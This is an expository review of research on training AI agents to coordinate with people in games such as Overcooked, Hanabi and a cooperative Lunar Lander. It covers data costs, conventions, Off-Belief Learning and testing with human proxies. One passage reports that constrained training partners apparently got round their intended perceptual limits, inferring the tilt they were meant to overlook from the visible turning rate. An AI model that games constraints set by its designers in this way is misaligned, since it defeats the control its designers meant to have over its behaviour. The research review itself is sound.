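Simmons and colleagues make assumptions about people's bodies and senses, which psychologists have measured for decades. The agent's partners all aim for the same reward as the agent, but they react late and overlook small changes.

The task is a modified version of *Lunar Lander*, a simple game in which a player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft safely. The agent controls the main engine and its partner controls the side thrusters. Both receive the same reward and neither can land alone, so the game is fully cooperative.

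Simmons and colleagues gave each of their 45 artificial training partners a different combination of delays and perceptual thresholds, using ranges from published experiments. Each partner has an average delay of 80 to 110 milliseconds for perceiving and deciding, another of 60 to 80 for moving, and a recovery period of 120 to 150 before it can act again. The delays vary from moment to moment, with an occasional long lapse. The partner notices a change in speed or tilt only when the change from the last value it noticed exceeds a threshold, which is between 7 and 11 per cent for speed and between 4.5 and 8 per cent for tilt, with adjustments for very small values.

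They compared the partners with 20 people from their own department and its surroundings, who each played ten games alone. They measured the distance between groups using 22 features of play, such as how long a player holds down a thruster. People were 4.12 from the constrained partners and 7.41 from agents without the constraints, while two random halves of the human group were on average 1.19 apart. The constraints made play more human, but the partners were still easy to tell apart from people.

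Realistic limits do not guarantee realistic behaviour, because a learning algorithm will find ways round them. The limits did bring the use of side thrusters closer to human levels. People pressed them 0.94 times a second, the constrained partners 1.62 times and the unconstrained agents 6.12 times. But reactions to tilt became slightly less human. People took 286 milliseconds to correct a tilt, the unconstrained agents 146 and the constrained partners 131. The researchers note that their filter leaves the rate of turning visible, so a partner may be able to work out the tilt it is supposed to overlook. The constrained partners were also idle less often than people, while the unconstrained agents were idle about as often as people.

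So far, Simmons and colleagues have tested the trained agents only with artificial partners. On average over four kinds of partner, agents trained with constrained partners scored 250.8, population-trained agents 251.7 and Fictitious Co-Play agents 244.4. Agents trained with constrained partners were the only ones to score higher with unfamiliar kinds of partner than with the kind they trained with. This may not be a sign of unusual robustness because, as the researchers acknowledge, constrained partners were the hardest for every agent to play with, so agents trained with them could expect to score higher with other kinds.

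They plan to have 100 people play with all four kinds of agent. Knott and colleagues' earlier results are a reason to wait for that study before relying on the method. Their hand-written planners paused about as often as people did, yet agents trained with those planners mostly did worse than those trained with clones.

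## What human data costs and what replacing it costs

One argument for training without human data is that it saves money. Strouse and colleagues call collecting recordings "onerous and expensive" and say their method also avoids possible privacy problems. Simmons and colleagues call large behavioural datasets and live human feedback expensive. If they are right, training without recordings should allow laboratories that cannot pay for them to do the research, and developers who have no users to record to build products.

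To record people, a researcher has to recruit and pay players, get approval from an ethics committee, and protect the players' privacy. Training can't start until this is done, and a new task usually needs new recordings. Artificial partners instead take computing time and some of the researchers' own time. Strouse and colleagues concede that choosing a diverse set of partners by hand is slow and introduces the researchers' biases.

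### The bill for one Overcooked study

The appendix to Strouse and colleagues' paper gives enough detail to estimate both costs. Computing is measured in GPU-days, each being one graphics processor running for a day. All the figures below are estimates. Those for recordings assume that players worked at the pace of the final test (300 steps a minute) and for the same pay (about $20.65 an hour).

| Item | Estimated cost | How the estimate works |
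|---|---|---|
| Recordings for both clones | 3.3 person-hours, $69 | 25 games of 1,200 steps, two players each |
| Share used to train the agent's partner | 1.7 person-hours, $34 | Half of the recordings |
| Final test with people | 59 person-hours, $1,224 | 114 people for 31.2 minutes, at $4.00 plus an average bonus of $6.74 |
| 32 artificial partners and one agent | About 100 GPU-days | 33 training runs, at about three days each |

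The recordings were by far the cheapest item. The project needed half of them for the test proxy anyway, so Fictitious Co-Play made only the other half unnecessary, saving about $34 of players' time. It needed 32 more training runs than the clone-trained agent, which added 96 GPU-days. The $34 would cover that extra computing only if a GPU cost less than 1.5 cents an hour.

The estimates are rough. The paper gives training times of three to eight days, depending on population size, and the table uses the low end because each partner trained alone. If every run had taken eight days, the total would be 264 GPU-days. If the paper's 60,000 recorded steps do not count both players, the recordings took twice the time in the table. The estimates also leave out the recruitment website's fees, time spent on instructions and practice, failed training runs and the researchers' salaries. None of these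 corrections is likely to make the recordings the expensive part.

The computing did improve the results, since people scored much more with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with the clone-trained one. A fair comparison would require knowing how many recordings a clone-trained agent needs to do equally well, which Strouse and colleagues did not measure. But even Carroll and colleagues' larger set, about an hour of play in each of five kitchens, comes to some 10 person-hours, or about $207 at the same rate, a sixth of the cost of the final test.

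Testing with people also takes most of the effort. It requires recruitment, a consent form, a browser version of the game, and an ethics review, which Strouse and colleagues obtained from DeepMind's research ethics committee. A team that tests its agents with people has to arrange all this however it trains the agents, and recording a few dozen more games then adds little work. A team can avoid these requirements entirely only if it tests solely with proxies built from recordings that somebody else made.

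### Computing became cheaper, people did not

The figure of a hundred GPU-days reflects training speeds in 2021. Older reinforcement learning systems spent much of their time running the game on CPUs and passing the results to the GPU. Jha and colleagues run everything on the GPU, from generating the kitchens to updating the network, with many copies of the game in parallel. They report up to 10 million steps a minute on a single GPU. At that speed, a billion steps take 100 minutes instead of three days, and all 33 runs of Fictitious Co-Play would take a little over two GPU-days. The true gain is probably smaller, because Strouse and colleagues' agents learned from images, which take more computing to process than a compact description of the kitchen.

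Researchers have used part of the gain to train agents for longer. Jha and colleagues trained each agent for three billion steps and stopped because of cost and time, while its scores with new partners were still rising. The agents in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* trained for just as long, at about 30,000 steps a second, so each took roughly a day on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Training six partners and a final agent therefore takes about seven GPU-days.

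An hour of a person's time costs about what it did in 2021. The totals in this table are estimates.

| Study | People | Minutes each | Pay each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strouse and colleagues | 114 | 31 | $10.74 on average | 59 hours, $1,224 |
| *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* | 119 | About 30 | $7 to $10 | 60 hours, $833 to $1,190 |
| *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* | 73 | 34 (median) | $11 | 41 hours, $803 |

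These sums are small for a company or a funded laboratory, but they shape the research. Jha and colleagues tested people in only two of the five kitchens, citing the expense. Now that computing is cheaper, a laboratory with one good GPU can afford artificial partners, and the human test is the expense it is most likely to cut.

### Paying again for each task

A recording of people in one kitchen is of limited use in another, so a designer who relies on clones needs new recordings for each new task. Population methods have the same problem. Jha and colleagues complain that these methods need a new population for every task, even for a slight variation on the old one. With n partners and K tasks, a population method needs K(n + 1) training runs, while clones need K runs and K sets of recordings. Both requirements grow in proportion to K, so a large number of tasks is not in itself a reason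 to prefer artificial partners to people.

The amount of training required depends on what counts as a task. Strouse and colleagues needed 33 runs because they trained every agent on all five kitchens at once. Training separately for each kitchen would have taken 165. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* did train the five single-kitchen methods it used for comparison that way, repeating the whole process in each kitchen.

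Published training times can also leave out the time spent training the population of partners. *CooT* (2025), which describes an agent that learns about its partner from their earlier games, reports about 19 hours of training for one random seed in one kitchen. That figure excludes training the partners and an agent to play well with each of them. Reproducing all of the paper's results, including those for rival methods, takes about 800 GPU-hours. Training an agent with a larger population also takes longer. *ZSC-Eval* (2023), a toolkit for comparing such methods, uses 50 million training steps with 12 partners and 100 million with 36.

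Two approaches reduce the amount of training needed. Yan and colleagues' noisy self-play needs no population, so each new task takes only one training run. Training across generated kitchens reduces the work further, because one agent serves every kitchen the generator can produce. But someone has to write the generator, and it covers only new arrangements of a known game. A new recipe or rule would require more programming and training.

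Other people can reuse recordings, an advantage that doesn't show up in the cost of a single project. In 2026, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* still built its human proxies from the recordings that Carroll and colleagues published in 2019. Each project that reuses them lowers the cost per project, and a small laboratory can use them for free.

### Where recordings are expensive

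Human data for Overcooked is easy to collect, because anyone can learn the game in minutes and an hour of play is enough for a usable clone. Hanabi takes far more data. Dizdarević and colleagues used 147,621 games to build their human proxies. If we guess that a game takes 20 minutes, these games represent about 114,000 person-hours and would cost about $2.4 million at Strouse and colleagues' rate. Experienced players would presumably cost more.

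The researchers did not have to buy the games, which came from hanab.live, a website where enthusiasts play for pleasure. But they released only 3,079 of them, about 2 per cent of the total, to prevent anyone from fitting an agent to the test and to encourage methods that need little data. An outside laboratory that wants more has to find its own source. More data would help a good deal. In three-player games with the proxies, an agent trained with a clone averaged 11.89 when the clone had learned from the released games and 18.80 when it had learned from the full set.

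Training artificial partners took a lot of computing in Hanabi too. For Fictitious Co-Play, Dizdarević and colleagues trained 36 agents and kept four copies of each, for a total of 144 partners. This required so much computing that they trained the final agent with only one random seed.

An hour of data costs more for physical tasks because people have to come to the equipment. *Moving Out* (2025) introduces an intermediate case, a computer game in which two players use joysticks to move objects of different sizes and weights, some of which take both players to move. The researchers recorded 36 college students in more than 1,000 games of about 30 seconds each, or roughly 17 person-hours of play. They then recruited four expert players for another 720 games with altered objects, and 32 people for the final test.

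They also found a way to get more training data from each recording. When a player makes nearly the same movement in two games but the partner acts differently in each, both partners' behaviours fit that movement, so a program can swap them to produce a game that nobody played. More than 99 per cent of these swaps were physically possible. In tests with people, the resulting agent and its partner delivered 65 per cent of the objects, compared with 39 per cent for an agent without the technique. The better agent also predicted the outcome of several possible actions before choosing one, so the improvement cannot be credited to the extra data alone.

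Recording people costs even more in homes, in clinics and on roads, because a robot needs hardware and supervision, a mistake can hurt someone, and patients are harder to recruit than people who like games. Replacing human data could save the most in these settings, but artificial partners need a simulator to act in, and *Moving Out* points out that the real world doesn't come with one. A billion steps of practice are cheap only after someone has built a good enough simulation of the kitchen or the ward, and the places where recording people costs the most are often hard to simulate.

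Computing is even less able to replace human data when the convention to be learned is a language. A developer building an assistant for speakers of a language with few recordings cannot get that language's vocabulary from self-play, however long the agents train. The agents may develop a code that works between them, but speakers of the language will not know it.

### Privacy and consent

A recording of someone moving onions around a grid in a game reveals very little about the player, and researchers can easily remove anything that identifies them. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) describes the usual precautions. The consent form stated what data the study collected and why, and that participants could withdraw. The researchers gave each person a random ID and stored no names, IP addresses, locations or device details.

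These precautions were for a test of finished agents, and a project needs such a test even if it trains without human data. In Strouse and colleagues' study, leaving out the 25 recorded games used for training would have spared at most 50 people from being recorded, but the test would still have recorded 114.

The 2026 study, however, used its data only for statistics and for reporting the research. Recordings used for training shape a model that may go into a product, and if a participant later withdraws, the developer may have to retrain the model to remove that person's influence.

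The privacy argument for avoiding human data is much stronger outside games. Video from a home shows faces, routines and visitors who never consented, and labelling it with a random ID does not make it anonymous. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers data about identifiable people but not truly anonymous data, and it sets stricter conditions for health data. A project that records patients has to follow such rules, whereas a game study can often stay outside them by collecting little data.

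### Who gains access

Training without human data helps small laboratories less than the argument for it suggests, at least in Overcooked. In 2021, a laboratory with one GPU would have needed about 14 weeks to train a Fictitious Co-Play agent and its partners, while one with 32 GPUs could have finished in under two weeks. A few hours of recorded human play would have been easier to obtain. Fast simulators have since removed most of the computing obstacle. But small laboratories can now afford to train without human data mainly because computing became cheaper, and they could already afford a few recordings.

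The gain from training without human data is clearer for developers who have no users yet. A company whose product is already in use can collect recordings as a by-product, as the Hanabi website did. A newcomer has no such recordings and cannot buy enough of them for a task that needs tens of thousands of games. It can use artificial partners to build a first version if the task has a simulator and a known reward.

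Training without human data gives some privacy to people who would otherwise be recorded at home or in a clinic. They gain less if the finished agent observes them to adapt, as many of these agents do.

### Who may be left out

An agent trained on recordings learns about the people in them, so it may be a worse partner for groups that the recordings miss. *Moving Out* split its participants into groups, trained agents on each group's recordings and paired agents from different groups. The share of objects delivered was 14 to 33 per cent lower, depending on the method, than with agents trained and tested on the same recordings. Training the agents separately may have caused part of the drop, but all the participants were college students, and members of the wider public would probably differ more from one another.

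Training on recordings can also disadvantage a minority that does appear in them. In the corridor example, the two cooks score 1 if they pass each other. Suppose that 90 per cent of people pass on the left, and that waiting to see which way the other cook leans lowers the score by 0.2. An agent trained on representative recordings learns to keep left, because that averages 0.9 and waiting averages 0.8. It then always collides with the one person in ten who passes on the right. An agent trained with artificial partners split evenly between left and right learns to wait, which lowers the average to 0.8 but gives everyone the same score.

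This works in the minority's favour only if its habits appear among the artificial partners. Passing on the right will appear, because it earns the same reward as passing on the left. A habit that lowers reward, such as stopping often to rest, will not usually survive in partners trained for a high score. One participant in Strouse and colleagues' study moved more slowly than their partners, and so preferred partners who accepted tomatoes and plates from them. The half-trained copies in the population are also slow, but only because they play badly, and an agent that has learned to work around a bad cook may ignore a slow cook who has a sensible plan.

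A test with people should catch such failures, but only those that affect the participants. Strouse and colleagues accepted only residents of the United States who had completed at least 20 earlier studies on the recruitment website, with an approval rate of 95 per cent or more. Jha and colleagues accepted only fluent English speakers, and acknowledge that this may have biased both the scores and the ratings. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, the participants' median age was 28.5. These studies would be unlikely to show that an agent works badly with older people, or with people who seldom use a computer.

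Strouse and colleagues suggest using data on people's preferences to adjust agents or reject some of them before release. That would bring back the costs of human data at a later stage. They also leave open whose preferences should count when people want different things from a partner.

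## Whether human conventions can be found without human data

Training without human data saves money only if the agent still learns conventions that people understand. Some conventions follow from the task. Hints are scarce in Hanabi, so it makes sense to use them on cards that a partner can play at once, and two strangers can each work this out. Other conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, are accidents of history, and a newcomer has to learn them by watching the traffic or asking.

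People's conventions are often partly reasoned out and partly agreed on. Bard and colleagues report that Hanabi players who write down their conventions often include the reasoning behind them, and that people play well together even without agreeing on a full set. Reasoning evidently helps a lot in Hanabi, but players would have little need to write their conventions down if they could all reason their way to the same ones.

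### Ten levers

In their 2020 paper on zero-shot coordination, Hu and colleagues use a small game to show what reasoning can achieve. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without seeing the other's choice. They score only if they choose the same lever, earning 1.0 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine better levers, because its copy always chooses the same one. The choice is random, so agents from two separate runs match about one time in nine and get an average reward of 0.11. Other-Play, the paper's method, chooses the lever with a reward of 0.9. It is the only lever with that reward, so two partners that have never trained together can both single it out.

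Other-Play gets there by shuffling labels during training. The agent still plays with a copy of itself, but in each game the copy sees the nine equal levers in a new random order, so a preference for lever 3 becomes a preference for any of the nine. If the agent chooses the 0.9 lever with probability p, its average score is

0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9.

If each player chooses the 0.9 lever with probability p, both choose it with probability p² and both avoid it with probability (1 − p)². When both avoid it, they have one chance in nine of matching. The average payoff is highest at p = 1, where it is 0.9.

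This reasoning assumes that the players share no labels for the nine equal levers, but people usually do share some. A person may choose the leftmost lever because it is leftmost. The economist Thomas Schelling asked where two people who had lost each other in New York City would go to meet. Some places stand out because of what people already know about the city, and Hu and colleagues deliberately exclude such knowledge from their problem.

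If 80 per cent of people choose one particular 1.0 lever and 10 per cent choose the 0.9 lever, an Other-Play agent averages 0.09 with people, while an agent that knows their habit averages 0.8. The habit cannot be deduced from the payoffs, but finding it takes very little data. In five recorded choices, the popular lever would have a majority about 94 per cent of the time. Hanabi needs far more recordings because its players face a vast number of different situations, and a convention may apply to only a few of them.

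### Shuffling the colours

To apply Other-Play to Hanabi, a designer has to specify which parts of the game are interchangeable. The colours are interchangeable because swapping red and blue throughout leaves the game unchanged. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) counts 5!, or 120, ways to rearrange them. In each training game, each player sees its own random rearrangement of the colours.

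Suppose an agent starts using a red hint to mean "discard your first card". Its partner sees the hint as red in only one game in five, so the code usually fails and training discourages it. A code based on ranks can survive, since a 1 and a 5 have different roles in the game. A code that treats all colours alike can also survive, and Hu and colleagues found one Other-Play agent that used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

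Even so, shuffling raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Training agents to predict which cards were playable raised it slightly more, to 17.65, and combining this with Other-Play raised it to 22.07. The researchers think this extra task encourages agents to act on what they actually know about the cards.

Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Both averages include points from lost games, which the official rules would not count. The players lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games with the Other-Play agent and 85 per cent with the self-play agent. On the same decks, the Other-Play agent did better in 15 comparisons, worse in three and equally well in two (p = .004).

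Relying on the designer to list a game's symmetries is a limitation. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, note that finding these symmetries is computationally hard. They instead train a chain of agents, each learning to play with the one below it, without supplying any symmetries. Hu and colleagues had tried such chains in 2020 without success, but Cui and colleagues got competitive results by training all the levels at once. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) keeps the idea behind Other-Play but learns a wider set of equivalences, including some that go beyond relabelling.

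### Ignoring what a hint implies

A hint in Hanabi gives a fact, such as a card's colour, and often implies something more, such as that the card is playable. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) trains an agent to rely on the fact and ignore what the hint implies.

The method starts with a policy π₀ that acts at random. The agent learns a new policy, π₁, on the assumption that π₀ made every move so far and that both players will follow π₁ from now on. In Hanabi, its belief about its own cards is

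belief(hand) ∝ prior(hand) · fit(hand) · π₀(partner's moves | hand),

where fit is 1 if the hand agrees with every hint and 0 if it does not. A random partner's choices do not depend on the agent's cards, so the last factor is the same for every hand and drops out. Only the literal content of the hints remains. The agent then makes the move with the highest expected score, given this belief and sensible play by both players afterwards.

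The researchers use a game about a pet to show why the agent must treat the past and the future differently. Alice sees whether the pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which it is. A right guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game and earn 1 point. Bob can decline to guess, which earns half a point.

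Self-play agents agree on a code for the light, but half the runs choose the opposite code, so agents from different runs score 10 in about half of their pairings and −10 in the rest. An agent trained to play with a random partner ends the game at once, because a random Bob would not use anything he learned. With Off-Belief Learning, Bob treats the light as meaningless but still guesses correctly if he sees the pet, so Alice removes the barrier and every pair scores 5. If people already had a shared code for the light, an agent would need to observe them to score 10 with them instead of 5.

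In theory, separate runs of Off-Belief Learning should all reach the same policy, π₁. This is because the best last move depends only on beliefs fixed by π₀, the best move before it depends only on those beliefs and the last move, and so on back to the start. The designer can then repeat the process with π₁ in place of π₀. At this second level, the agent assumes that its partner plays sensibly, so if the partner avoids a move that looks good, the agent infers that the partner probably knows a reason to avoid it. Each further level allows one more step of this reasoning.

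The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi. The clone learned from games on BoardGameArena, a website for playing board games.

| Training method | With itself | With separately trained agents | With a clone of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| K-level reasoning | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
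| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

An agent without any conventions scores nearly 21 in Hanabi, so much of the game needs none. Other-Play agents do slightly better than these level 1 agents in cross-play but much worse with the clone, so agents from separate training runs can agree with each other without agreeing with people. They may do worse with the clone partly because they consistently use rank hints to tell a partner to play a card, while people rely on colour and rank about equally. Agents at the higher levels of Off-Belief Learning also rely on both about equally, although they never trained on human games. This is good evidence that reasoning can recover some human conventions.

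Off-Belief Learning does badly with the ten levers. When both players make a single move at the same time, there are no earlier moves to interpret, and the method is identical to self-play. Hu and colleagues suggest treating such moves as if one player went first, unseen by the other. The second player then assumes that the first chose at random from all ten levers, which makes a 1.0 lever worth 0.1 and the 0.9 lever worth 0.09. The second player therefore picks one of the nine 1.0 levers at random, the first player expects this and does the same, and they match one time in nine. Adding further levels of reasoning doesn't change this. Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning both use the structure of the game but give different answers, so a designer without human data also has to guess which kind of reasoning people use.

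### With and without recordings on one leaderboard

Dizdarević and colleagues tested both methods alongside agents trained on human data. In their challenge, an agent plays 1,000 games with human proxies based on the full set of recordings from hanab.live. Designers may train only on the released games, 1,858 for two players and 1,221 for three. The table shows the average scores on the first leaderboard, published in 2025, with medians in brackets. The agent in the last row used the full set, so it is included only for comparison.

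| Method | Human data | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 (22) | – |
| Best response to a clone | Released games | 19.41 (20) | 11.89 (12) |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 (16) | 11.55 (6) |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 (19) | 12.87 (18) |
| Self-play with a KL penalty | Released games | 12.76 (15) | 14.03 (16) |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 (14) | 6.34 (0) |
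| DeepSeek-R1, with conventions described | Written description | 9.91 (0) | 14.62 (18) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None supplied | 5.43 (0) | 14.38 (18) |
| Clone alone | Released games | 2.12 (0) | 3.31 (0) |
| Best response to a clone | Full set | 22.59 (23) | 18.80 (19) |

In the two-player game, Off-Belief Learning beats every agent limited to the released games, but a best response to a clone trained on all 101,096 two-player games scores higher. If the best response's score rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of games, it would overtake Off-Belief Learning at about 14,000 games. This estimate is rough because it rests on only two data points. The full-data agent also had an advantage in the test, because its training partner learned from the same recordings as the proxies. It scored 22.59, close to the proxies' own 22.76.

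How a method uses a small set of recordings matters as much as having them. The clone scores only 2.12 with the proxies, but the best response, an agent trained as the clone's partner, scores 19.41. An agent can evidently learn a good deal about what people's hints mean from a clone that keeps losing its lives. The KL penalty, which uses the same recordings, does much worse than the best response with two players but better with three, so neither approach is reliably better with this little data.

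Other-Play's median score of 19 is far above its average of 13.91. It often plays nearly as well as the best response to a clone, but many games end with very low scores, probably because the team loses all its lives after a misread hint. Fictitious Co-Play outscored a clone-trained agent with people in Overcooked, but in Hanabi it scores more than five points lower than one. Its training partners may cover too few of Hanabi's possible conventions, although the score comes from a single final agent, and another might have done better.

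Off-Belief Learning has no three-player score on the leaderboard because the researchers did not have a trained three-player agent. In the original 2021 experiments, its best three-player agent scored 14.09 with a clone of human players, compared with 12.18 for Other-Play. That lead is much smaller than its eight-point lead with two players, so its leaderboard success may not carry over to larger teams.

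DeepSeek-R1, a language model that was not trained to play Hanabi, nearly doubled its two-player score when given a description of hanab.live players' conventions, but its three-player score barely changed. It played only 100 games in each condition. If its three-player results were a mixture of zeros and scores around 18, their averages would have a standard error of about 0.7. Its three-player lead over the KL-penalty agent, 14.62 to 14.03, could therefore be due to chance. Much stronger language models have appeared since.

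Written descriptions of conventions are also human data, and they are easy to collect once players have published them. A language model's general training data may already include such descriptions, which makes "without human data" hard to define for that model. A game invented for the test would avoid some of this difficulty. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes one, a toy version of Hanabi with payoffs altered to be symmetrical, so that players have to coordinate on a choice the payoffs do not determine.

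The ranking also depends on which people the test partner represents. The released two-player games from hanab.live, where players follow a shared set of conventions, average 23.37 points. The games from BoardGameArena average 15.88. Level 4 of Off-Belief Learning scored 21.04 with proxies for hanab.live players but 16.76 with the clone of BoardGameArena players. The proxies may be easier partners because they imitate better players, or because their extra training made them less fragile than a plain clone.

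### Equal scores, unequal partners

None of these leaderboard scores comes from games with people, and people may care about more than the score. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, a hand-written program. Half started with one agent and half with the other, and nobody knew which was which. The researchers expected people to score more with Other-Play and to prefer it.

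The scores did not differ significantly (p = .709), but people's opinions did, favouring SmartBot on seven of eight comparison questions, including which agent people preferred, trusted and understood better. The exception was mental effort. Some people found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up on working with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

The 19 people who rated themselves as experienced judged Other-Play more harshly than the ten novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. The three people who reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play still gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 57 points over three games with Other-Play and only 28 with SmartBot.

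The study had only 29 participants, and scores vary widely from game to game, so it could have missed a moderate difference in score. It also doesn't isolate the effect of conventions, because the agents differ in almost every respect. But SmartBot's rules include common human conventions, which may explain why experienced players in particular found it easier to understand. Its programmer included these conventions using knowledge of how people play, without recordings of human games.

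A learning agent can also pick up human conventions from such a program. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) describes a study in which 94 people played with another person, with a rule-based agent, and with a learned agent that had trained with the rule-based one. The learned agent used no recordings directly, but the rule-based agent was derived from human play.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study that tested eight Hanabi agents, three of them trained with Off-Belief Learning, with 241 people. The team's score again predicted people's preferences only weakly. The variety of an agent's actions and its performance with unrelated agents were both better predictors. People also disliked moves that looked irrational to them, such as discarding a card that was certainly playable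 given the agent's information. Human players were needed to show that these properties matter, although a designer can measure all of them without human players.

High scores within one method were again a poor guide to compatibility with other agents. The level 4 agent had the best average with separately trained agents of its own kind, 23.93, but averaged only 13.54 with the whole pool, while Other-Play averaged 16.40. The pool included several agents related to Other-Play, which probably raised its average. Siu and colleagues had to leave out agents that imitate people because their developers had not released them, so we cannot tell from the study whether people would have preferred an agent trained on recordings of human play.

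### Experts, beginners and 240,000 games

Hu, Wu and colleagues at Meta (2022) tested agents of that kind with people in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*. They obtained about 240,000 two-player games from BoardGameArena, more than a hundred times as many as the challenge released. One of their agents was a plain best response to a clone. The other, piKL3, used the same recordings in three ways. The researchers improved the clone by letting it look ahead while staying close to human play, which gave them training partners at several levels of skill. They then trained an agent to play with these partners and penalized it for departing from human habits. During a real game, the agent also looked ahead before each move, mainly to avoid serious mistakes in unfamiliar situations.

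They recruited 56 testers, from newcomers to experts, and paired each with both agents and a human expert, in random order and under random usernames. The agents paused before moving so that their speed would not reveal that they were agents. The table shows average scores for all testers and for the three larger groups.

| Testers | With a human expert | With best response to a clone | With piKL3 |
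|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| 17 beginners | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

The researchers conclude that both agents outperformed the human experts, but the evidence is weak. piKL3's lead of 2.6 points is about 1.4 times its standard error if the two averages are independent, though the uncertainty may be smaller because the same testers played with both. The two agents' overall scores are too close to show which is better.

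Experts did best with other experts, and Hu and colleagues suggest this is because the expert community has settled on a few well-known sets of conventions. Their habits worked poorly with beginners. Human conventions therefore differ from group to group, and an agent trained on recorded games learns only the conventions of the group that played them. The researchers note that experts tend to play on other websites, so even 240,000 games contained little of what an agent needed to play like an expert's usual partner.

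In a second experiment, experts were paid 60 cents a point to play up to 20 games each, alternating between the two agents and knowing which was which. They averaged 22.23 points over 113 games with piKL3 and 21.21 over 111 games with the simpler agent (p = .097). They reached the maximum score in 31.9 per cent of games with piKL3 and 22.5 per cent with the simpler agent (p = .058). Both differences favour piKL3, but neither is significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

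Hu and colleagues did not compare their agents with agents trained without human data because they thought the comparison would be unfair. They write that such agents score about 16 with a similar clone, while their own two agents score about 23. This gap overstates how much recordings of human games help an agent play with people. The simpler agent scored 23.19 with the clone it had trained with, but averaged 16.73 with the 56 testers. Off-Belief Learning, which uses no human data, might have lost more or less than this when moved from a clone to people. Siu and colleagues tested it with people but had no agent trained on recordings to compare it with, so the two approaches have been compared in Hanabi only with proxies for human players.

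## Whether human proxies can replace people in testing

Once a test proxy is built, a laboratory can run thousands of games with it overnight at little cost, and other laboratories can use the same proxy. Each new study with people has to recruit different players, so if its scores are lower, the players may be the cause rather than the agents. Dizdarević and colleagues built their Hanabi proxies because tests with people are expensive and hard to reproduce.

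A proxy does not have to score as people do, because the purpose of most tests is to compare agents. Suppose a researcher compares agents A and B, using a proxy P in place of people H. The error in the comparison is

[ J(A, P) − J(B, P) ] − [ J(A, H) − J(B, H) ] = [ J(A, P) − J(A, H) ] − [ J(B, P) − J(B, H) ].

If the proxy is slow and lowers every agent's score by two soups, the two brackets on the right cancel and the comparison is still correct. The comparison is misleading only when the proxy lowers one agent's score more than another's. This happened in Carroll and colleagues' study, where people learned to step around the rigid self-play agents and the proxy did not. It can also happen when an agent has trained with a clone made from the same recordings as the proxy, because the agent has already adapted to some of the proxy's habits.

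Proxies have other weaknesses that can favour one agent over another. Gaps in the recordings they are trained on carry over into their play, they usually learn little or nothing about their partner during play, and developers can tune an agent to them. Testing with proxies also cannot show whether people would find an agent annoying to play with.

### The Overcooked clones

Carroll and colleagues' clones played much worse than people in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. This weakens the test most in Forced Coordination, where the cooks depend on each other most. If the clone seldom does its half of the work, every agent scores close to zero, and the scores reveal little about which agents are better.

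Carroll and colleagues kept their clones from getting stuck by making them move randomly after three steps in one place. This also makes the clones less like real players, who often stand still. At the rate Knott and colleagues found in other kitchens, about 0.6 pauses per step, a run of three pauses would begin at about one step in five (0.6³ ≈ 0.22), so the rule would often replace ordinary waiting with random movement. Tests with these clones would therefore favor agents that cope well with random movement over agents that cope well with a partner who waits.

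Newer studies still rely on the same small set of recordings. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* divides the 2019 games into training and test sets and clones its test proxies from the test set, which holds five games for each of four kitchens and three for Forced Coordination. A game averages about 1,200 steps, or four minutes at five steps a second, so each proxy was trained on about 12 to 20 minutes of play. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* uses the recordings and the cloning model that come with the Overcooked software. A common proxy makes results easier to compare, but the studies that use it share its errors. If the few people in those games had an unusual habit, these studies may all be wrong in the same way, even when their results agree.

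### Tuning an agent to its test

Researchers can fit an agent to a proxy without training on it, by trying several versions and keeping the one that scores best. Suppose a team has ten versions that people would find equally good, and their scores with the proxy differ only because some happen to suit its quirks. If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of the ten will score about 1.5σ above the average, and the best of a hundred about 2.5σ. Playing more games with the proxy does not remove this bias, because the winning version really does play better with it.

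Strouse and colleagues used human data, in the form of proxy scores, to help choose their agents, so they risked choosing agents that suited the proxy rather than people. Their final test with people protected the result from this bias. People do not share all of the proxy's quirks, so an agent chosen for suiting the proxy would have lost that advantage.

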